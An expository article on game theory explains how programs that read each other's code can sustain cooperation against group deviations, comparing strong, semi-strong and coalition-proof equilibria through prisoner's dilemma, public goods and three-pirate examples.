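# Group deviations and coalition-proof equilibria among programs that read each other's code

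## Programs as strategies, and what it means for a group to deviate

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. The program reads the text of the other players' programs, then outputs an action in an ordinary game with actions and payoffs, called the base game. Economists and computer scientists study program games because a program can encode a conditional promise, such as to cooperate with any player whose code contains the same promise. The theory also applies beyond software. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions as possible programs, as long as each party can inspect the other's.

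Most of the theory considers deviations by one player at a time. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no single player gains by rewriting their own program. But players can also rewrite their programs together, and two players may gain by doing so even when no player could gain alone. Game theorists developed several tests of stability against group deviations long before program games existed. The tests differ in which joint deviations they treat as threats to stability.

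### Two dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models in program games, uses the traditional payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player more whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who follow their own interest get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only profile (one choice for each player) from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

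The linear public goods game extends the same conflict to n players. Each player has an endowment of 1 and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The pool multiplies all contributions by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and pays out the result in equal shares to everyone, contributors or not:

payoff = (1 − own contribution) + (r/n) × (sum of all contributions)

Nax and Perc (2015), in *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods*, study the version of the public goods game in which a player contributes everything or nothing. A contributed unit returns only r/n to its contributor, which is less than 1, so each player does better by keeping it, and zero contribution is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet each player ends up with r if all contribute and only 1 if nobody does. With four players and r = 2, each gets 2 under full contribution, while a lone free-rider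 keeps 1 and collects 1.5 from the pool, for a total of 2.5.

### Cooperating with a copy

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions to run and a file that other programs can read and compare. This lets two players cooperate in equilibrium in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each submits a program that compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not.

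If both do so, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of a game played only once. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching when both programs defect against everyone.

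Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the copy-matching trick to J. V. Howard, who in 1988 wrote a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when fed its own text. Howard also saw that a few extra spaces in the source code break the match, although the program still does exactly the same thing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, similarly object that two communities that each write a slightly different copy-matching program will defect on each other. Later researchers therefore designed programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, or that simulate the opponent and respond to what it does. Joint rewriting is a problem for all these designs, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow for copy-matching.

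### The theorem for many players

With more than two players, "defect if the texts differ" is no longer a complete instruction, because the programs must also specify how to treat the player whose text differs. Tennenholtz's answer uses player i's minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold i to, randomising if need be, when i plays a best reply to them. In the linear public goods game, the others hurt a player most by contributing nothing. The player's best reply is also to contribute nothing, so everyone's minimax value is 1.

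Suppose the players want to bring about some agreed profile, such as full contribution. All of them submit the same text. When player j's copy runs, it works as follows:

1. It stores a table with everyone's agreed action and, for each possible deviator, the action that each other player must take to hold that deviator to the minimax value.
2. It compares player 1's program with its own text. If they differ, it outputs j's part in the punishment of player 1 and stops.
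3. If they match, it goes on to player 2's program, then player 3's, and so on in index order, and it punishes the first player whose text differs.
4. If all the texts match, it outputs j's agreed action.

The copies are identical as files but can output different actions, since each one looks up the index of the player who submitted it.

If player i alone submits something else, every other program detects the mismatch at i and joins in the punishment, so i gets at most the minimax value. Tennenholtz uses this to prove Theorem 2 of the paper, that any profile giving every player at least their minimax value is played by some program equilibrium. The payoffs that program equilibria can reach are therefore exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Payoffs are feasible if some profile of independently chosen actions, randomised or not, produces them. They are individually rational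 if nobody gets less than their minimax value. In the four-player public goods game, full contribution qualifies because it gives each player 2 and the minimax value is 1. A lone free-rider gets 1 instead of the 2.5 they would have made in the base game.

Theorem 2 resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, in which players deter deviations by punishing them in later rounds. Here, players can punish a deviation within a single round because their programs read each other's code.

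The theorem covers only deviations by a single player. Its proof lets player i change programs "while the others stick to it", and the definition of program equilibrium considers only such deviations. If two players change their programs together, the remaining copies punish the one with the lower index, and the other may well gain. A different definition is needed to determine whether an agreement survives group deviations.

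### Strong equilibrium

Robert Aumann proposed the most demanding one in 1959. A coalition is any set of players, from one player to all of them, and the players who do not belong to it are the outsiders. A profile is a strong equilibrium if no coalition has a joint deviation that makes every one of its members strictly better off while the outsiders keep to their strategies. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, put it in symbols. Let σ be the profile, S a coalition, τ(S) any joint deviation by its members and σ(−S) what the outsiders play. Then for every S and every τ(S) there must be at least one member i with

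u(i) under σ ≥ u(i) under σ(−S) and τ(S).

A group won't deviate if even one member doesn't gain. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) also defines a more demanding "strictly strong" version of equilibrium, which a coalition can upset if at least one member gains and none loses. The two versions differ when a deviation leaves some member's payoff unchanged. Here, "strong" refers to the version in which every member of the deviating group must gain.

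The question of what groups can do to a cooperative agreement is as old as the theory of repeated cooperation. Aumann first connected the idea with repetition. In *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, Aumann (1960) summarizes the earlier theorem as relating the payoffs acceptable in a single play of a game to the average payoffs at strong equilibrium points when the same players repeat it.

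A graded version limits the size of the coalitions. *Stability Scores* (2011) defines a profile as strong up to size k if no coalition of at most k players has a deviation that makes all its members strictly better off. With k = 1 this is Nash equilibrium, and with k = n it is Aumann's concept. If k players start contributing in the public goods game when nobody else does, each of them receives rk/n instead of 1, which is an improvement only when k exceeds n/r. With four players and r = 2, two new contributors still get 1 each, but three get 1.5 each, so zero contribution is strong up to size 2 but not up to size 3.

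The linear public goods game has no strong equilibrium, as Nax and Perc point out. A strong equilibrium must also be a Nash equilibrium, and the members of a large enough group can all gain by deviating together from the game's only Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has none either, because both players gain by moving together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

### Coalition-proof equilibrium

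Perhaps this move should not count against mutual defection. After the two players agree to cooperate, either can still defect and collect 5 instead of 3, and both know this. If nothing binds them, the agreement will not hold, so it is an odd reason to call mutual defection unstable.

In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) consider players who can talk freely beforehand but cannot make binding commitments, so any meaningful agreement has to be self-enforcing. Strong equilibrium must resist even group deviations that are not themselves self-enforcing. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, call this requirement too strong and use the prisoner's dilemma to show why.

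A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only the self-enforcing deviations. The definition is recursive, and with three players one can write it out in full:

- A deviation by one player is always self-enforcing, because a single player contains no smaller group that could break it.
- A joint deviation by two players is self-enforcing if, once they have made it, neither of them gains by changing again alone.
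- A joint deviation by all three is self-enforcing if, once they have made it, no single player gains by changing again alone and no pair has a further deviation that benefits both and is itself self-enforcing by the rule for two players.

A profile is coalition-proof if no coalition of any size has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off. At each stage, everyone outside the deviating group keeps their current strategy. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because, if both players switched to cooperation, either would gain by defecting again.

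Even this milder test can leave a game with no stable profile. Moreno and Wooders describe a three-player version of matching pennies. Each player picks heads or tails. If all three coins match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each from player 3; if not, player 3 wins a penny from each of them. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 both play heads while player 3 plays tails. Players 1 and 2 can then switch to tails together, and neither will go back on the switch because each now has the highest payoff in the game. The same pair can upset every other Nash equilibrium in a similar way. The game does have a stable outcome if players 1 and 2 can toss a shared coin to decide which face both will show, because player 3 cannot predict them and no coalition can improve on the result. In another of their examples, a shared coin does not help, because whichever of the three players has the lowest payoff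 can always find a partner for a self-enforcing deviation.

Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, objects to a different feature of the definition, the rule that only members of the deviating coalition may deviate again. Xue bases the objection on a three-player game in which player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A or B. Each cell lists their payoffs in that order.

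| | L, and player 3 plays A | R, and player 3 plays A | L, and player 3 plays B | R, and player 3 plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 1 |

The profile (U, L, A) is a Nash equilibrium, but players 1 and 2 can move together to (D, R, A) and raise their payoffs from 2 to 3. Neither then wants to change strategy alone, so the deviation is self-enforcing and (U, L, A) is not coalition-proof. This definition holds player 3's strategy fixed. But the move leaves player 3 with 0, so player 3 would rather switch to B, which leads to (D, R, B), where player 1 gets only 1. If player 1 had foreseen this, they would not have joined the deviation.

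### Semi-strong equilibrium, and how the tests nest

*Congestion games with failures* (Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies players who share unreliable resources. These games do not in general have a strong equilibrium, so the paper uses a slightly weaker test, semi-strong equilibrium, which is still stricter than coalition-proofness. In a semi-strong equilibrium, a group may have a joint deviation that benefits all its members, but at least one of them would then gain by changing strategy again alone.

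Geffner and Tennenholtz illustrate this with three pirates who own 300 coins. If all cooperate, each gets 100. If exactly two defect, they overpower the third and take 150 each. Any other number of defectors results in the equal split. Universal cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but two pirates can gain by defecting together, and neither then has a reason to back out. In a modified game, each pirate can also betray. A pirate who betrays a lone defector kills that partner and keeps all 300 coins, while two pirates who betray each other both die. Two pirates still gain by defecting together, so universal cooperation is still not a strong equilibrium. However, it is now semi-strong, because either defector would rather betray the other.

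Every strong equilibrium is semi-strong, every semi-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof (as Penn and colleagues note), and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Under the semi-strong test, a joint deviation fails only if a single member would desert it. Under the coalition-proof test, it also fails if a smaller group would desert it together in a further deviation that is itself stable. The coalition-proof test therefore rules out more deviations, so more profiles pass it. The two tests differ only for deviations by three or more players, since the only smaller groups within a pair are its single members.

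### Fixed programs in place of fixed actions

All these tests hold the outsiders' strategies fixed. In another tradition in game theory, built around the core, the analyst must state an assumption about what outsiders do. An outcome is in the core if, under that assumption, no coalition can act on its own to make all its members better off. In the public goods game with four players and r = 2, full contribution gives each player 2. If outsiders go on contributing when someone leaves the agreement, a single player can get 2.5 by leaving, so full contribution is not in the core. If outsiders instead stop contributing as soon as anyone leaves, no coalition can get more than 2 for all its members, and full contribution is in the core. Much of the argument over international agreements, and over conditional commitments by which a party ties its contribution to those of others, is about which assumption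 is right.

When a coalition deviates in a program game, the outsiders' programs stay fixed, but their actions may change because the programs read the coalition's new code before acting. A coalition considering a joint rewrite must therefore work out how the outsiders' programs will respond. Outsiders can retaliate within the single round, but the coalition can read their code in advance to see exactly how they would retaliate, and can look for a rewrite that the outsiders' programs handle badly.

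Xue's game shows how much the change can matter. Suppose all three players submit the same program, which plays U for player 1, L for player 2 and A for player 3 if the three texts match. If any text differs, it still plays U for player 1 and L for player 2, but B for player 3. In the base game, players 1 and 2 could upset (U, L, A) by moving together. In the program game, their joint rewrite makes player 3's program play B, and player 1 then gets at most 1, which is no gain. Neither gains by rewriting alone, since player 1 would get 0 and player 2 at most 2. Player 3 already gets 1, the highest payoff available to that player, so no coalition that includes player 3 can benefit all its members. (U, L, A) is therefore the outcome of a strong equilibrium of the program game, although it is not even coalition-proof in the base game.

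When programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a pair of copy-matching programs is a strong equilibrium, because a lone deviator's payoff falls to 1 and the two players cannot both get more than 3. Bernheim and colleagues' defence of mutual defection no longer applies. Two players whose programs always defect can jointly switch to copy-matching programs, and neither then gains by rewriting again. Their agreement to cooperate is therefore self-enforcing, which it was not in the base game.

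| Profile | Nash | Coalition-proof | Semi-strong | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, base game: both defect | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma, program game: both programs always defect | yes | no | no | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma, program game: both programs match copies | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Three pirates: all cooperate | yes | no | no | no |
| Three pirates who can betray: all cooperate | yes | yes | yes | no |
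| Xue's game, base game: (U, L, A) | yes | no | no | no |
| Xue's game, program game: (U, L, A) by the common text | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With two players, the only group is the pair itself, and the two cannot both gain by leaving an efficient outcome. With three or more, the outsiders must be able to punish a group that deviates. Programs that compare texts can detect who has changed their code but not what the new code will do, so the outsiders' response can depend only on who deviated. An agreement is therefore a strong equilibrium only if, for every possible set of deviators, the outsiders have a response that leaves at least one deviator no better off than before, whatever actions the deviators choose. Theorem 2 guarantees such a response against a single deviator, but whether one exists against a larger set depends on the base game.

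## A public goods game: which groups gain by free-riding together

In the linear public goods game, the outsiders can always respond to a deviating coalition so that at least one of its members is no better off. Each unit in the pool returns r/n to every player, so an outsider who stops contributing lowers every deviator's payoff by r/n, and nobody has to work out whom to punish. It is harder to determine how strict the programs need to be.

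### Contributing only if all programs match

Five players each have 1 unit, and r = 3, so every unit in the pool returns 3/5 = 0.6 to each player. All five submit the same program, which contributes the whole unit if all five texts are identical and nothing otherwise. Everyone contributes, and each player gets 0.6 × 5 = 3.

Now let a coalition of s players rewrite their programs. The texts no longer all match, so the outsiders contribute nothing and the pool holds only what the coalition puts in. If its members contribute c each on average, their average payoff is

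1 − c + (r/n) × sc = 1 + c × (rs/n − 1).

This is linear in c, so it is highest either when the members keep everything (c = 0), which gives each of them 1, or when they contribute everything (c = 1), which gives each of them rs/n. A coalition therefore earns, per member, at most the larger of 1 and rs/n.

| Players who rewrite (n = 5, r = 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff each if they keep everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
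| Payoff each if they contribute everything | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3 |

Both numbers are below r whenever s is smaller than n, and when all n players rewrite together, their average payoff cannot exceed r. So at least one member of any coalition gets r or less. No coalition can make all its members better off, so full contribution is a strong equilibrium.

The argument is about averages, so it also applies to coalitions whose members pay each other. A coalition of fewer than n players loses in total, so the winners could not compensate the losers. For the same reason, no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off, so full contribution also meets the stricter condition that *Stability Scores* calls super-strong equilibrium.

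Tennenholtz's program, which punishes only the first player whose text differs, does equally well in this game. It punishes any player by contributing nothing, which hurts all the other deviators just as much.

*Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) uses a different method to get a strong equilibrium in dilemmas with many players. Before play, each player agrees that any departure from cooperation will forfeit slightly more than the largest gain it could bring. In the linear game, keeping the unit gains a player 1 − r/n whatever the others do, which is 0.4 with n = 5 and r = 3. A forfeit just above 0.4 makes contributing the best choice for each player, and members of a group that stops contributing together do even worse than a lone free-rider. Someone has to enforce the contract, but the other players never need to cut their own contributions.

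### Outsiders who contribute whatever happens

Programs that always contribute are the opposite extreme. Because they never respond to free-riding, a coalition's gain against them is the amount a response would have to take away to deter the coalition.

If s players keep their units while the other n − s contribute, each deviator gets 1 + r(n − s)/n. Under full contribution each had r. The difference is

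1 + r(n − s)/n − r = 1 − rs/n.

Each member saves the 1 unit they would have contributed, but loses r/n for every unit missing from the pool, including the units their partners withheld. A group of s members therefore gains only if s is below n/r.

With ten players and r = 2, n/r is 5. A lone free-rider gets 2.8 instead of 2, two get 2.6 each, three get 2.4 and four get 2.2. Five get exactly 2, so they gain nothing, and six get only 1.8. Withholding only part of their units doesn't help six players either, because their average payoff rises with every unit they put back and reaches 2 only when they contribute in full.

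When everyone free-rides, n/r is also the size of the largest group whose members cannot all gain by contributing together. Nax and Perc study players who adjust their contributions according to how past changes affected their payoffs, and find that this maximum size helps determine how much the players contribute in the long run.

So the outsiders need to deter only small groups. A coalition of six would gain nothing by free-riding together, although any one member would still gain by free-riding alone.

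### Asking for a minimum number of matching programs

A program can soften the all-or-nothing test by contributing if at least m of the n texts match. If all n players submit this program and m is less than n, up to n − m of them can switch to a program that never contributes, and the rest will still contribute. Those who switch gain whenever there are fewer than n/r of them.

With ten players, r = 2 and a minimum of seven matching programs, one, two or three players can free-ride and get 2.8, 2.6 or 2.4 each, respectively. A fourth deviator would reduce the number of matching programs to six, and the rest would stop contributing. If the minimum is raised to nine, pairs and trios can no longer gain by free-riding, but a single player can still get 2.8. Full contribution is not even a program equilibrium when the minimum is below n, because one player can always gain by free-riding.

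Cooperation can still hold when the number of contributors exactly equals the minimum. In the five-player game with r = 3, suppose the minimum is three, three players submit the conditional program, and two submit programs that always keep the unit. The pool holds 3 units and returns 1.8 to each player, so the contributors get 1.8 and the free-riders get 2.8. No single player gains by rewriting their program. A contributor who switches to keeping the unit gets 1, because the other two then keep theirs as well. A free-rider who starts contributing gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is less than 2.8.

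However, all five would gain by switching together to the program that requires five matching texts, which gives each of them 3. This new arrangement is a strong equilibrium, so no group has a reason to deviate from it. The partial arrangement therefore fails the coalition-proof test as well as the stricter ones.

This escape is not always available. A free-rider gets 1 + rm/n when m others contribute, and full contribution is better for the free-rider only if there are more than n/r free-riders. With five players and r = 3, that means at least two. If the minimum is four and four players contribute, they get 2.4 each and the lone free-rider gets 3.4. That is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game, so no coalition that includes the free-rider can benefit all its members. The contributors cannot gain on their own either. If one, two or three of them rewrite, the others stop contributing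 and the deviators get at most 1.8 each. If all four rewrite, they still get at most 2.4 each. This unequal outcome is a strong equilibrium too.

The outcome with one free-rider would not survive if the players could make side payments. Moving to full contribution would lower the free-rider's payoff by 0.4 and raise each other player's by 0.6, so if each of the other four paid the free-rider 0.15, all five would be better off.

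Laboratory subjects have faced much the same choice between strict and lenient conditions. In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) let players decide whether to join an institution. It forces its members to contribute everything, but only if enough players join. They show that if the required minimum is above n/r, either exactly the minimum number join in equilibrium or no institution forms. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had shown in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* that institutions covering only some of the players can form in equilibrium.

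Gerber and colleagues put 196 participants, mostly students, into groups of four for ten rounds. Each player had 20 units per round, and each contributed unit paid 0.4 to each group member, so r = 1.6 and n/r = 2.5. Some groups needed all four players to join, and others needed at least three. Still others first tried for all four and, if that failed, tried again with a minimum of three.

| Rule | Rounds in which an institution formed | Average contribution, out of 20 |
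|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 44% | 9.3 |
| Four first, then at least three | 53% | 12.4 |

The weaker rule did not produce more institutions, even though it needs fewer people to agree. The differences in the first column are not statistically significant. Individual players were more likely to join when the rule required everyone, which made up for the larger number needed. Under the minimum of three, most of the institutions that formed left one player out, and players outside an institution contributed only 2.5 units on average. Gerber and colleagues also point out that players who dislike earning less than a free-rider may prefer no institution to one with three members.

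### The mildest response that deters every group

The all-or-nothing test deters every coalition, but it punishes far more than it needs to. Suppose instead that each outsider contributes a fraction x after s players deviate. If the deviators keep everything, each gets

1 + (r/n) × (n − s)x.

This is no more than r as long as

x ≤ n(r − 1) / (r(n − s)).

The formula rises with s and reaches 1 at s = n/r. Beyond that point the coalition gains nothing by free-riding, so the outsiders can keep contributing in full. The mildest sufficient response is therefore to contribute this fraction, capped at 1. The table gives the values for ten players and r = 2, where the formula reduces to 5/(10 − s).

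| Deviators | Payoff per deviator if outsiders do not respond | Most that each outsider can contribute | Total from outsiders | Payoff per outsider at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.556 | 5 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.625 | 5 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.714 | 5 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.833 | 5 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 to 9 | 1.8 down to 1.2 | 1 | 4 down to 1 | 0.80 down to 0.20 |

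The fourth column shows why larger coalitions need less punishment. Each deviator's free-riding shrinks the pool, which lowers the other deviators' payoffs. A free-rider gets 1 plus 0.2 for every unit in the pool, so the payoff falls to 2 once the pool is down to 5 units. One deviator leaves 9 units, so the outsiders have to withdraw 4. Two deviators leave 8, so the outsiders have to withdraw 3. Five deviators leave only 5, so the outsiders don't have to withdraw any.

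At these levels, a coalition of up to five that keeps everything gets exactly 2 each, so its members are indifferent. If the outsiders contributed slightly less than the table allows, the coalition's members would be strictly worse off. If players can contribute only all or nothing, the common program can use their index numbers to pick five outsiders who keep contributing.

A coalition might try to exploit the leniency towards larger groups by having five players change their texts, with four still contributing and only one keeping its unit. The five players outside the coalition would count five deviators and contribute in full. The free-rider would get 2.8, a gain of 0.8, but the other four members would get 1.8 each, a combined loss of 0.8, so the coalition would have no gain to share.

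Total withdrawal leaves every outsider with 1. The graded response leaves outsiders better off than that when there are one to four deviators, but worse off when there are six or more, because they then contribute to a pool that returns them less than 1. The fractions in the table are upper limits, so when there are six or more deviators a program can stop contributing altogether without weakening the deterrent.

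A proportionate response also works when the game repeats. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose a strategy called Linear Compensation, in which each player's required contribution depends on how far everyone fell short in the previous period:

new requirement = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

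Suppose three players each have a target of 10, one falls short by 3, and the factor is 1.5. The average shortfall is 1, so this player's shortfall is 2 above the average. Next period that player must contribute 10 + 1.5 × 2 = 13 and the others 8.5 each, which keeps the total at 30. Once everyone complies, the requirements return to 10.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that if the factor is large enough, no group can gain from any sequence of shortfalls, so the strategy is a strong equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Their proof also uses the group's joint payoff, because if the group as a whole loses, at least one member must lose. Since the total never drops during a punishment, the players have no common interest in cancelling it.

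A program in a one-shot game cannot do this, because there is no next period in which the deviators could make up the difference. It can only shrink the pool, which also lowers the outsiders' payoffs. Linear Compensation, however, makes the demanding assumption that contributions have no upper or lower limit, so that the response to a long run of shortfalls can keep growing.

### Programs that fail by accident

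Strict tests can prevent cooperation when programs fail by accident, for instance because a file is corrupted or someone installs the wrong version. Suppose each program independently has a 2% chance of failing, and a failed program matches no other and contributes nothing. The probability that every program works is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, in a group of five and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, in a group of fifty.

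With r = 3, the all-or-nothing test then gives an average payoff of 2.81 in the group of five and 1.73 in the group of fifty. Programs that always contributed would average 2.96 in either group if nobody took advantage of them. Human groups also have more trouble reaching unanimity as they grow, though for different reasons. In laboratory experiments, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) find that institutions almost never form once groups grow from four to eight or twelve people.

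The strong-equilibrium result also fails when accidents can happen, because all fifty players could raise their average payoff from 1.73 to 2.96 by agreeing to contribute unconditionally. That agreement is not self-enforcing, since each player would then gain by free-riding. They could instead agree to tolerate one mismatch and stop contributing only once there are two. This option is more modest, but no player would gain by deviating from it alone.

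This is because accidents often use up the one mismatch that the programs tolerate. Suppose one of the fifty players has a working program. The chance that none of the other 49 programs fails is 37%, and the chance that exactly one fails is also 37%. If the player contributes, the payoff is 3 in the first case, 2.94 in the second and 1 otherwise, which averages 2.46. If the player free-rides, their own program is the tolerated mismatch, so a single accident elsewhere makes everyone stop contributing. The free-rider gets 3.94 with a probability of 37% and 1 otherwise, which averages 2.09.

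Contributing is therefore better, and the whole group gains by switching from the all-or-nothing test to the more tolerant one. With fifty players and this failure rate, the all-or-nothing test is not even semi-strong.

In the group of five, accidents are too rare for this to work. If the programs tolerated one mismatch, a free-rider would average 3.21 and a contributor 2.95.

The graded response needs an adjustment too. The table treats every mismatch as part of one coalition, so a lone free-rider can gain when another program has failed by accident. With ten players and r = 2, suppose one program fails by accident. The other nine players contribute 0.556 each and get 1.44. If one of them had chosen to free-ride, the programs would have counted two deviators, the eight outsiders would have kept the pool at 5 units, and the free-rider would have got 2.

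A free-rider thus gets 2 whether or not one other program fails, while a contributor gets 2 only if none does. Free-riding therefore has a slightly higher average payoff, however rare failures are. The programs can prevent this by responding a little more harshly than the table requires. At a 2% failure rate, holding the pool just below 4.5 units instead of 5 is enough to deter a lone free-rider. After one mismatch, each of the other nine programs then contributes just under half a unit.

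### What matching, simulation and proof reveal about deviators

Exact text comparison shows how many programs changed and who submitted them, which is all the graded response needs. But it also counts a program as changed when the player only added a blank line and would have contributed as before. Among ten players with r = 2, one such harmless edit would cut the other nine players' contributions nearly in half.

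A program can use simulation to find out what another program does. In the version that Cooper and colleagues start from, a program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies the result. The simulated program may start its own simulation, but the chain ends once a program cooperates without simulating.

With three or more players, each program can pick one other player at random and copy that player's simulated action. Cooper and colleagues test this on a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, and each defector keeps 2. In units of the endowment, this is the linear public goods game with n = 3 and r = 1.5. If one player defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability

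p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

The deviator gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each of the other two players who defects in response. The net gain is q − 2p, which is zero or less as long as ε is at most 1/3.

Their calculation covers a single deviator, and the n/r condition extends it to groups. Here n/r is 2, so a pair could not gain by free-riding even if the third player always cooperated. Cooperation is therefore a strong equilibrium.

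Random simulation also works for ten players with r = 2. The programs don't count the players who stop contributing, but they still contribute less when more players stop. With ε = 0.1, an outsider contributes half the time after one player stops and a third of the time after two do. Both rates are below the limits in the table.

Whether a coalition can gain by free-riding depends on who simulates whom. Cooper and colleagues also mention a ring, in which each player simulates the next and the last simulates player 1. In a ring of ten with r = 2, players 10 and 1 can form a coalition in which player 10 contributes unconditionally and player 1 keeps its unit. Only player 10 simulates player 1, so the other eight go on contributing. Player 1 gets 2.8 and player 10 gets 1.8, for a total of 4.6 instead of 4. Player 10 would want a side payment to make up for its loss of 0.2, and player 1's gain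 of 0.8 is enough to cover it. Under random simulation, the same deviation would bring the pair's total below 4, because some outsiders would simulate player 1 directly.

Simulating one player cannot identify the original defector, since that player may be defecting only because someone else did. The linear game does not require this information, but other games do. Simulating everyone would provide it, but the simulations can multiply faster than they end. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows that a program that simulates n opponents starts n(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one when n is at least 2 and ε is small.

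Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that fixes how deep the simulations go. Each program can then reconstruct a history of everyone's simulated actions and find the first defector. A version of their program works without shared random numbers in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, as in the linear public goods game. In these games, it can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax values. Both results concern deviations by one player.

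Programs that simulate each other can also defect by accident. The same forum post describes a program that simulates its opponent and copies the result, but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. It therefore defects against a slow opponent even if that opponent would have cooperated, and to the other players this looks the same as free-riding.

Programs can also look for a proof of what the others will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a fixed length and cooperates only if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies seem bound to defect, since each can cooperate only after proving that the other will. When Critch and colleagues presented the puzzle in talks to roughly 100 computer science students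 and faculty, about 95% expected defection.

Two copies cooperate if the length limit is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. A short enough proof of it would make both copies cooperate, so the theorem applies. Such a proof therefore exists, and both copies find it.

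The same reasoning applies to n copies of a program that contributes only if it proves that all the others will. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no such program contributes while someone else free-rides. If any member of a coalition contributes less than the full unit, every outsider contributes nothing, so the calculation for the all-or-nothing test still applies. Full contribution is again a strong equilibrium, and players can now write their programs in different ways.

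Contributors still have to write programs that others can analyse. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse within the length limit. When the search for a proof fails, the other program may therefore belong to a free-rider or to a willing contributor whose code is unreadable. Cooperating with unreadable programs by default would let a coalition free-ride by deliberately tangling its code. It can also lead honest players to defect. Critch and colleagues show that two copies of the mirror-image program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, defect against each other.

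## Three small games that test how an outsider can punish a pair

In the public goods game, an outsider who stops contributing hurts every deviator, whoever they are and whatever they plan to do. In other games, an action that hurts a lone deviator may help a pair, and sometimes an outsider can hurt a pair only by working out what the pair is about to do.

Three games with three players each show these possibilities. In each, players 1 and 2 consider rewriting their programs together while player 3's program stays fixed. The first game uses the pirates of Geffner and Tennenholtz. The other two are constructed examples, and the results about programs come from short calculations using the definitions, not from a published theorem.

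### Three pirates who read each other's code

In the base game, each pirate gets 100 coins unless exactly two defect and take 150 each, so universal cooperation is not a strong equilibrium.

Suppose instead that each pirate submits a program that cooperates if all three texts match and defects otherwise. If pirates 1 and 2 rewrite their programs, pirate 3's program defects, which leaves the pair with four joint replies.

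| Pirate 1 | Pirate 2 | Defectors, counting pirate 3 | Coins for pirates 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 1 | 100, 100, 100 |
| defects | cooperates | 2 | 150, 0, 150 |
| cooperates | defects | 2 | 0, 150, 150 |
| defects | defects | 3 | 100, 100, 100 |

No row gives both members of the pair more than 100. Randomising between the rows or sharing the loot afterwards would not help, because the pair never collects more than the 200 coins it had under cooperation. The game is symmetric, so the same is true of the other two pairs. A lone pirate who rewrites their program faces two defectors and gets 100 by defecting too, or 0 by cooperating. All three together cannot get more than 300. Universal cooperation is therefore a strong equilibrium of the program game, and the pirates do not need an extra action such as betrayal to stabilise it.

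The program works because universal defection is a strong equilibrium of the base game. The table lists everything pirates 1 and 2 could do to upset it. When the code changes, pirate 3's program defects, as that equilibrium requires. Universal defection pays each pirate 100 coins, the same as cooperation, and is just as safe, so conditional code protects their agreement to cooperate without making anyone richer.

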